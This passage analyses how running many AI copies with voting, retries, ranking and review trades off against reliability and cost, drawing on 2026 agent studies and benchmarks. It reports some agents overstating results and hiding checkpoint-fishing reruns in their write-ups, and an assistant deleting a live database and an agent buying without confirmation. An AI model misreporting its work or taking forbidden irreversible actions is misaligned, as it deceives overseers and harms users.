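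Some systems that write mathematical proofs in ordinary language also use review. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes one that scored 30 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, without a formal proof checker or other tools. It generated many proofs, refined them using AI criticism and kept promising versions from earlier rounds, which limits the damage a bad revision can do. Its developers also credit the use of several versions of the model and a thorough final selection, so the score does not show how much review contributed. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a similar system that instructs its reviewer to report every error and gap but not to correct any. A separate step does the rewriting.

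A reviewer that can run tests protects correct work more directly, because the system can discard revisions that fail. For the reviewer that repairs 40% of wrong work and spoils 15% of correct work, tests that accept 90% of its successful repairs and 10% of its damaging changes would lower the repair rate to 36% and the corruption rate to 1.5%. One review would then raise accuracy from 80% to 86% instead of lowering it to 76%. Repeated reviews would bring accuracy close to 96% instead of 73%, provided that the tests don't keep accepting the same mistakes.

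## Work with no cheap check or no second try

Tests can protect good work from a bad reviewer because they are quick, take few resources, and can be run as often as needed. Much of the work that Karnofsky's copies would do has no check of this kind, for at least one of three reasons. Finding out whether the work is right may take a long time or a lot of resources, as with a line of research or a business strategy. The standard may be a matter of judgement, as with a design, an essay or code that other people will have to maintain. Or the action may be irreversible, as with a sent message, a payment or a surgical cut. A single job can have all three problems. For example, a company that launches a product cannot undo the launch, has to judge the design by taste, and learns only much later whether the idea was sound.

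### Slow or expensive answers

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, retrying takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and someone has to check each one. Suppose an AI copy proposes new battery materials for $10 each, a laboratory tests them for $10,000 each, and 10% of them work. Finding one that works takes ten tests on average and costs about $100,100, of which only $100 pays for the AI's proposals.

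Cheap copies can still save money by deciding what to test. Suppose an AI judge approves 60% of the good materials and 20% of the bad ones. By the odds formula for imperfect checks, one in four approved materials works, so the laboratory needs four tests on average instead of ten. The copies must make about 17 proposals, and the total is about $40,200 plus the cost of judging. Using the judge as a filter saves more than half of the money, even though it would be useless as a final check because three quarters of the materials it approves fail. Ranking and review therefore keep much of their value as long as a real test follows.

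Voting helps less with choosing a line of research, because it only returns the model's most common opinion. Many strategic decisions can't be retried, because a company can follow only one strategy at a time and may never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. Where trials can run in parallel, ten teams of copies can finish ten year-long trials in one year, but the same trials would take ten years if each depended on the result of the last.

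### What agents have done with research questions

AI research is a natural test case because AI companies hope to hand it over to copies of their models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. The test measured their results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

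On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

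This is a form of retrying against a noisy check, and more copies would make it worse. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of a hundred runs will score about 2.5 points above the average by chance. A careful researcher would rerun the winner from scratch and give the old method as many tries, but that means running more of the expensive tests.

Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several experiments with negative results. So coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that they plan to repeat the test.

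Their agents had a score to improve, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions without one. They took the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade what the agents wrote. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPU time for experiments.

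The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the human authors. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The experiment also required the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction, much as the writer did in the business reports of Agachan and colleagues. The repair rate therefore stayed close to zero, and extra reviewers would probably have produced more of the same criticism. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent,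 so a shortage of money was not the obstacle.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Agents do better on smaller pieces of research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest estimates of how often its coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be entirely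 due to better models.

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. The lack of a check cannot fully explain this spread, because programmers can test serving code. According to an earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

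None of these three sets of results isolates the effect of adding copies. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were already using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, but OpenAI's success rates do not compare large groups of agents with small ones. A direct test would give the same open-ended question to one copy, ten copies and a hundred, let each group choose what to submit, and have experts grade the submissions without knowing which group wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which parallel agents outperformed a human baseline by finding better ways to train a strong model under supervision by a weaker one. A program scored those agents' results, so the project shows what parallel agents can do when their work can be checked automatically.

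### Matters of judgement

An essay or a piece of code can be judged without waiting years, but a knowledgeable person has to read it and may want things the request never mentioned. The software company Cognition built the benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) around this problem. It tests whether the maintainers of an open-source project, the people responsible for its code, would accept an AI's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, and each spent over 40 hours per task on the request, a reference solution and the grading criteria. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other changes get a weighted score.

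At the benchmark's launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The score includes partial credit, so 45.5% is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is to write a faster version of a program that compares networks. The instructions specify that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast, list the cases it must handle, and describe the hidden tests. An agent can check each attempt against such a specification and keep retrying. A FrontierCode request is more like a colleague's message. It might report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part. A thorough programmer would find and fix both. If no copy looks for the second bug, every attempt leaves it unfixed, and neither a vote nor an AI judge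 can select a complete one.

Ranking is the best of the four methods for matters of judgement, because the judge only has to pick the better of two attempts. Copies cannot vote on whole designs or essays, but they can vote on narrow questions, such as whether a change duplicates an existing function. Retrying is possible, but it uses up a person's time, since a maintainer who receives twenty attempts has to read them all. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, a field report by OpenAI and academic partners found a similar burden in science. Agents could update and speed up old research programs, but much of the work then shifted to verifying the results.

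A reviewer can help if it knows more than the worker about what the user wants. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much such knowledge is worth on OSWorld, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by clicking and typing on an ordinary computer. They compared retries with clearer instructions and with retries in which a simulated user explained what had gone wrong:

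| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, one attempt | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Original instructions, up to five retries without explanation | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Clearer instructions, one attempt | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Up to five retries with an explanation of each failure | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than five retries did, Claude about as much, and Kimi less. Explanations helped every model. These gains are probably larger than a real user would see, because the researchers took the clarifications from the program that graded the tasks, and the simulated user knew how that program had judged each attempt. A real user may not know what they want until they see a draft that lacks it.

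Epoch AI applied a similar standard to office work by giving AI models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when Epoch AI graded them by the standards it expects of people.

### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

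Without an outside check, ranking and review are useful only if a copy judges work better than it produces it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this difference the generation-verification gap and distinguish three kinds. The computational kind exists because checking a solution can take much less work than finding one. The aesthetic kind is like a reader recognising great prose that they couldn't write. The factual kind is like the difference between picking a name from a list and remembering it.

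Davidson and colleagues studied the factual kind by teaching models made-up facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 such facts, and regularly asked them both to name the cure and to judge whether a given cure was right. In every model family, models could recognise a fact before they could state it. The ability to recognise facts also lasted longer when the models were then trained on unrelated facts.

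Leading commercial models showed a similar pattern when tested on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could do both with the best-known ones. Between these extremes, they could recognise facts that they could not state. A second copy acting as a judge therefore helps most with facts that appeared only a moderate number of times in the model's training data.

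Updating a fact causes a different problem. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models gave the new version when asked for the fact, but accepted both versions when asked about each separately. If a ministry has a new head, a model trained this way might name the right person and still approve a draft letter addressed to the previous one. Looking up the name would catch the mistake, but adding more copies as judges would not, because the new training would have left the same old fact in all of them.

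These results do not carry over to judging aesthetic quality, which has no objective measure, so it is much harder to say how often a model judge is right. Davidson and colleagues note that models have preferred a stronger model's work to their own without being able to match it, which is encouraging for using models to rank work.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

All-runs success, the share of tasks on which every attempt is correct, is the right measure for irreversible work that an agent does repeatedly. In such work every attempt takes effect, so one failure does damage even if all the others succeed, whereas a system that can discard its failures needs only one success. An agent that pays suppliers once a week and gets each payment right 99% of the time has only a 59% chance of going a year without a mistake.

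For a single irreversible action, the success rate *p* on that particular task matters most. One run isn't enough to measure it, and even ten successes in a row leave a good deal of doubt, because an agent with a 74% success rate would manage that about 5% of the time.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 36% of the tasks every time and about another 42% in only some of the runs. With a perfect check and up to ten tries per task, an operator could get about 78% of the tasks done. Without the check and retries, the operator could depend on the agent for only about 36%.

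They also estimated all-runs success over three attempts for the three models in the earlier table. To do this for a task, they count how many of the possible groups of three runs contain no failure. If 8 out of 10 runs succeed, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups do, which gives 47%. The last column below shows what all-runs success would be if every task were equally hard for the model:

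| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

The actual figures are much higher than those in the last column because failures cluster on certain tasks. An operator can leave those tasks to people.

Removing the randomness from a model's output did not solve the problem. In tests with three smaller models at temperature zero, all-runs success over three attempts rose by about 5 percentage points for two and fell by almost 6 for the third. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment between runs also lowered Claude's all-runs success on the same tasks, from 61.2% to 55.7%.

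All-runs success counts every failure equally, but a misspelt file name and a deleted database are not equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They score the severity of a broken rule as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculate a safety score as

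1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity).

An agent that destroys a database on 1% of its tasks scores 0.99 by this formula, which sounds excellent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately, because good behaviour on ordinary tasks would otherwise hide rare disasters. For comparison, they cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

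### Getting some second tries back

An operator can recover some retries by having the copies rehearse in a simulation, where their mistakes do no harm. The copies work on a replica of the real system, a test or an AI judge picks the best plan, and the agent then carries out only that plan on the real system. Cheap copies can also rehearse often enough to reveal rare failures. An operator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and few operators could establish that without a simulation.

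Rehearsal helps only to the extent that the replica matches the real environment, and Claude's sensitivity to cosmetic changes suggests that even small differences can matter. A good plan also does not guarantee good execution. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had agents follow plans refined over two rounds. Starting from the clearer instructions, agents increased the share of tasks they completed in all three attempts from 57.6% to 65.1% with GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% with Kimi, but with Claude the share fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

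Staging divides the work into preparation, which the copies can repeat, and a final step, which they cannot. For example, an email can be saved as a draft, a payment can be held in a queue until the evening, and a new version of a program can go to 1% of users first. A backup makes even a deletion reversible. Voting, retrying, ranking and review are all possible before the final step, but afterwards a reviewer can only report the damage. Staging adds delay, which some work does not allow, such as when a robot is steadying a falling patient.

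Copies can also vote immediately before an action, as they did at every move in MAKER, and pass the decision to a person if they disagree. Suppose that each copy independently proposes a certain wrong action 1% of the time in ordinary situations. Suppose also that one situation in a thousand is misleading, so that each copy proposes the wrong action 90% of the time and the right one otherwise. If the system acts only when all the copies agree, the results are:

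| Copies that must agree | Wrong actions per 100,000 decisions | Decisions passed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,089 | 0% |
| 2 | 91 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 73 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 35 | 9.6% |

Adding a second copy prevents more than nine-tenths of the wrong actions, because it catches nearly all the random ones. Almost all the remaining wrong actions come from misleading situations, and adding more copies mainly sends more work to people. Ten copies still act wrongly in about a third of the misleading situations. A simulation, a different model or a fresh piece of evidence might reveal what has misled them. The vote must also cover every detail that matters, since copies may agree to pay a supplier but disagree on the amount.

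### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear check and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explain why such a gap would matter. They expect quick progress where success is easy to measure, such as making AI systems run more efficiently, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in AI as a whole. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

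1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Speeding up 80% of research a hundredfold would make the whole 4.8 times as fast. If ten times as many copies raised the hundredfold to a thousandfold, the total would rise only to 5.0. But if AI could speed up 95% of the work a hundredfold, research would go 17 times as fast. On this argument, bringing more kinds of work within AI's reach is worth far more than running more copies on the kinds it can already do.

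Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a position in this debate and that this could influence their research. There is strong evidence for a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing. Two rejected papers provide evidence from only one point in time. The best score on FrontierCode fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, but only because the new version has larger tasks and stricter criteria. OpenAI's estimates cover two dates, and success rose by about the same number of percentage points on longer tasks as on shorter ones. But researchers had chosen to hand over these tasks, so they probably include few of the most open-ended questions.

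One reply is that people can break much open-ended work into parts that a program can check. A benchmark from Berkeley called FrontierCS 2 does this with published research. Its creators deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 computer science papers and asked agents to write something better within five hours, without the internet. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them. This is impressive, since the original work took trained researchers ingenuity. But people had already chosen the problem, built the surrounding software and decided how to measure success. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed largely at similar choices, such as what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an approach.

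FrontierCode also turns judgement into checks. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the first version had 81% fewer false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro. However, each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare, which is practical for a benchmark but rarely for an everyday request. AI copies could write the criteria instead, but Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that another language model is not an independent source of truth, because its errors are related to those of the model it checks.

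The other reply is that AI judges improve along with the models. GPT-6 Astra already writes much better checks than GPT-5.1, and a better judge would make ranking and the choice of experiments more valuable. But in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers could already recognise that the papers were weak and say why. The agents needed to abandon a failing approach and try another, but they did not, even after dozens of rounds of correct criticism.

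## What reliability costs in copies

Where voting, retrying, ranking or review does work, its cost in attempts gives a headcount to set beside Karnofsky's. Take one attempt by one copy as the unit. The cost of a reliable result, *C*, is the average number of attempts it takes plus the cost of the checks, also measured in attempts. *N* copies then do the work of

*N* / *C*

effective workers, each of which would get every task right first time in the time a copy takes for one attempt.

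A comparison with people also depends on hours worked. Li and Bye assume that agents run through nights and weekends, so one copy works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. If an attempt takes as long as a person would need for the task, multiplying the number of effective workers by 4.2 gives the equivalent number of full-time employees. The examples below leave this factor out.

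### One million copies

Suppose a million copies each have a 50% chance of success on every task. With a perfect check, a correct result takes two attempts on average. If each check takes a tenth as much work as an attempt, *C* is 2.2 and the million copies do the work of about 455,000 workers. If the copies vote in groups of 25 instead, *C* is 25.

| Method, with *p* = 50% | Cost per result, in attempts | Effective workers |
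|---|---|---|
| Retries, perfect check costing 0.1 attempts | 2.2 | 455,000 |
| Retries, perfect check costing 1 attempt | 4 | 250,000 |
| Retries, perfect check costing 10 attempts | 22 | 45,000 |
| Vote among 25 | 25 | 40,000 |

The last row holds only if the vote produces reliable answers. If *p* = 50% and five wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, the right answer wins a vote among 25 copies about 99% of the time. But if the question has only two possible answers, 25 copies with the same *p* do no better than one.

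If a method can't reach the reliability the work requires, the number of effective workers is zero, however many copies there are. With imperfect checks, the number can drop to zero suddenly. Suppose the work must be 99% reliable, and a check accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If *p* = 50%, only 90% of the accepted answers are correct, so the number is zero. If three such checks make their mistakes independently, 99.9% of the answers that pass all three are correct. Each result then takes about 3.3 attempts, so a million copies are equivalent to about 306,000 workers. But if one wrong attempt in twenty passes every check of this kind, accuracy never exceeds about 94%, and the number is zero again.

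Using the average success rate can also overstate how many workers the copies amount to. If half of the tasks have *p* = 90% and half have *p* = 10%, the average is still 50%, but the hard tasks take an average of ten attempts each. With a perfect check that takes little work, the average work per completed task rises from the equivalent of 2.2 attempts to 6.1, and the number of workers falls to about 164,000. If *p* is zero on some tasks, the copies can't complete those tasks, however many workers they amount to on the rest.

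Whole jobs usually include some such tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the group tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for employees. That result does not rule out a team of copies meeting the standard, and a model that falls short can still take over part of a job. But an employer who wanted to hand over the whole job could not plan for it by dividing the number of copies by the average number needed for reliable work.

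### When one worker takes thousands of copies

Shulman's guess about "dumber AIs" corresponds to a *C* in the thousands. With retries against a cheap, perfect check, *C* reaches 1,000 when *p* falls to about 0.11%. At *p* = 0.1%, there are 999 wrong attempts for every correct one, so for 99% of accepted answers to be correct, the check must be about 100,000 times as likely to pass a correct attempt as a wrong one. A proof checker can be that accurate, but hardly any test suite or AI judge comes close.

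Voting needs thousands of copies only when the two leading answers are almost equally common. On a question with two possible answers, 99% reliability takes about 130 votes if each copy has a 60% chance of being right, and about 3,400 if the chance is 52%. Thousands of attempts are seldom worthwhile for ranking either, because the gain from a good judge grows slowly with the number of attempts, and a poor judge may start to favour bad ones.

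How the work is divided matters as much as *p*. Suppose a task has ten steps, a copy gets each one right half the time, and a perfect check takes a tenth as much work as whatever it checks. A system that can check only the finished task needs 1,024 attempts on average, or about 1,126 attempts' worth of work including the checks. If it can check every step, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole task takes 2.2 attempts' worth of work. So replacing one worker could take over a thousand of these copies or just over two, depending on whether somebody can check the intermediate results.

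Shulman's ratio is therefore plausible for searches where success is rare but easy to recognise, such as looking for a proof. It is much less plausible for the AI research he was discussing, where checking a result often requires an expensive training run.

### A cheap model many times or a strong one once

An operator with a fixed amount of hardware can run many copies of a small model or fewer copies of a large one. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run either tens to hundreds of millions of the most capable agents or about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. That is very roughly 10 to 60 times as many agents. The DeepSeek agents would produce more reliable results in total only if they needed fewer than 10 to 60 times as many attempts for each one.

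The cost of checking often decides whether a weak or a strong model is cheaper per success. Suppose a weak model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while a strong one costs $2 and succeeds 60% of the time. If a perfect check is free, a success costs $2.00 with the weak model and $3.33 with the strong one. If each check costs $1, a success costs $22 with the weak model and $5 with the strong one, because the weak model needs an average of 20 checks per success. The strong model is cheaper whenever a check costs more than about 7 cents.

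For the million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, the check was a vote and a cheap model was the best buy. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the total as roughly

*csk* / (2*p* − 1),

where *c* is the price of one answer, *s* the number of steps and *k* the required lead. Among the models from commercial providers, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost, although GPT-4.1-nano charged less per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that it would have been cheaper than the more expensive reasoning models even if those had never made a mistake. The open model GPT-OSS-20B would have cost less still, but the service that hosted it was less dependable.

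A low error rate adds little value here because voting removes random errors with few extra copies. By the paper's formulas, a 95% chance of a perfect solution requires a three-vote lead if copies get one move in 1,000 wrong, and a two-vote lead if they get one in 10,000 wrong. It is therefore worth paying only about 50% more per answer for a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

Hard mathematics problems gave the opposite result. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes entries to the third AI Mathematical Olympiad. Each program had five hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip, to solve 50 problems of International Mathematical Olympiad standard. Nitarach's system gave each problem an equal share of the remaining time, let several copies reason and run Python code in parallel, and took a vote weighted by confidence. It stopped early if enough copies agreed.

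| Model | Votes per problem | Problems solved, out of 50 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 39.3 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 28.3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 31.0 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 26 | 1 |

With 32 votes, the smaller model solved fewer problems than with 8. Nitarach attributes this to the time limit, because 32 copies sharing one chip each had less time to work, and estimates that accuracy per attempt fell from 61% to 52%. The 32-vote result comes from one run, which is weak evidence of a decline because the three runs with 8 votes ranged from 28 to 35. It also doesn't show that extra votes would have hurt if each copy had kept its full time. But any decision about how many copies to run has to account for the time limit, because copies that share a chip also share its computing power.

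The gap of eight problems between the two models is more certain, and no number of votes in the experiment closed it. The larger model uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one, so it needs only about 40% more arithmetic per token, although it takes up far more memory. By comparison, going from 8 votes to 32 quadruples the number of attempts.

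Nitarach also tried to improve the larger model's results by giving the voters different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. None of the changes to prompts and sampling reliably beat the original setup. A prompt that told the model to start by writing code scored 41 once, then 38 and 34 in two repeat runs.

Better selection might have helped more. The competition's hosts found that GPT-OSS-120B solved about 45.5 of 50 private problems at least once when given 20 attempts at each, and about 49 when given 100. Nitarach's voted runs solved 39.3 on average, though not necessarily on the same set of problems. Given many attempts, this model therefore produces nearly all the right answers a stronger model could add, but only a system that can recognise them would benefit.

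On a single Towers of Hanoi move, small models were nearly as accurate as large ones, so the choice came down to price. On the competition's olympiad problems, the smaller model was wrong more often, and voting could not correct its most common errors. A cheap model is worth using when its most common answer is right, or when a cheap and accurate check can find its rare correct answers.

### Falling prices

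The cost of extra attempts is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

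The price of a given benchmark score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium at first, before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to the price of real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and found that the cost of running the leading models had risen 3- to 18-fold a year.

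If the price of an attempt kept falling 13-fold a year, then in about 15 months 25 attempts would cost what one does today, and in about 2.7 years a thousand would. The number of copies would grow more slowly, because it depends on chips. At the rate estimated in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents would take about two years to grow 25-fold. Cheaper attempts do not raise a method's ceiling or lower the price of a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's time.

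Large runs are still expensive. OpenAI reports that its attempts at the Millennium problems and several others used about 300 billion output tokens in all. Simon Willison, who writes about AI on his blog, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 for each of the 10,000 agents. OpenAI used an unreleased model whose running cost is unknown, and the estimates leave out the cost of the text the agents read.

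If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. Nobody knows how long a person would have needed, so we can't use this total to work out how many agents one mathematician was worth.

### The price of longer tasks

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a forum post, combined agent prices with Ord's original model, in which an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task. Stakenborg assumed that an agent takes 80 steps to do an hour of human work, that each step costs about $0.22, or somewhat more on long tasks, and that the agent completes half of all five-hour tasks. A person was assumed to cost $150 an hour. Because the agent starts over after every failure, its cost grows exponentially with task length, while the person's cost grows linearly.

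The last column below keeps Stakenborg's prices but replaces the constant rate with Hamilton's declining one, using the Weibull curve with *c* = 0.6:

| Length of task | Person | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $597 | about $510 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $3,286 | about $1,500 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $243,000 | about $10,700 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $124 million | about $74,000 |

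Stakenborg announced an updated version the day after the original post, following a comment from Ord. The revision lowers the estimate for an 80-hour task from about 10,000 times the human cost to about six times. The agent's cost still grows faster than the person's, but far more gradually than Stakenborg first estimated. The exact figures for long tasks remain uncertain because they depend on the part of the curve with the least data.

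Both versions make the agent repeat the whole task after a failure. Stakenborg notes that people can often rescue a partly finished attempt, and that dividing a 24-hour task into shorter pieces could cut its cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. However, some tasks are hard to divide cleanly, and each handover can lose information.

The original estimate also includes only a few hours of oversight per task, but a system that retries has to check every attempt. With the declining failure rate, a 40-hour task takes about 11 attempts. If an expert at $150 an hour needed four hours to check each one, checking alone would cost about $6,700. That is more than paying a person to do the task, so the agent would not be worth using even if its tokens were free.

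Longer time horizons help much more, because the agent needs fewer attempts and therefore fewer checks. If the agent could complete half of all ten-hour tasks instead of half of all five-hour tasks, a 40-hour task would take about 5 attempts instead of 11. Stakenborg cites METR's finding that this horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that such trends leave out the cost of the work. Ord sees moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs have been rising too, though others dispute this.

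### What copies can do at the same time

The number of effective workers measures how many separate tasks the copies can finish in the time one attempt takes. If a million copies amount to 455,000 workers, they can finish 455,000 tasks in that time, but they cannot finish one task 455,000 times as fast.

Votes run in parallel, so a vote among 25 copies can take little longer than a single attempt if there is enough hardware. Retries can also run in parallel, but this takes more total work. With *p* = 50% and a check that takes a tenth as much work as an attempt, retrying one attempt at a time takes the work of 2.2 attempts on average. Starting seven attempts at once gives a 99% chance of a success in the first round, but it takes the work of 7.7 attempts, because the copies often finish several correct attempts when one would do. A million copies running seven attempts at once amount to about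 130,000 workers, compared with 455,000 if they retry one attempt at a time.

Rounds of review have to happen one after another, because a reviewer needs a draft and a writer needs the comments. Three rounds of reviewing and revising take at least three times as long as one, even if a thousand reviewers read each draft. The same limit applies to any step that depends on an earlier result. MAKER could collect the votes on each move in parallel, but it could not start the next move until it had a winner. If each move took two seconds, the full puzzle would take about 24 days, however many copies it used.

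The forum post *How large of an army could you make* uses an olympiad problem to illustrate the difference between more copies and more thinking time. A billion people with one second each would fail to solve it, but one person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, should find it easy. The post estimates that a human-level AI would think at least 100 times as fast as a person. That speed would help with steps that depend on earlier ones in a way that more copies cannot. But it would shorten only the thinking, so an agent that needs the result of a week-long experiment would still have to wait a week.

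Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents are useful mainly for solving many problems faster, while their gains on harder problems diminish quickly and may stop altogether. Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments are a loose measure of useful work, since agents also write code and analyse results, and each experiment may have become more ambitious. Naam also acknowledges that there is little experimental data on large groups of agents. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a rise in tokens as an equal rise in the number of workers, because much of the extra thinking may not help produce the next result.
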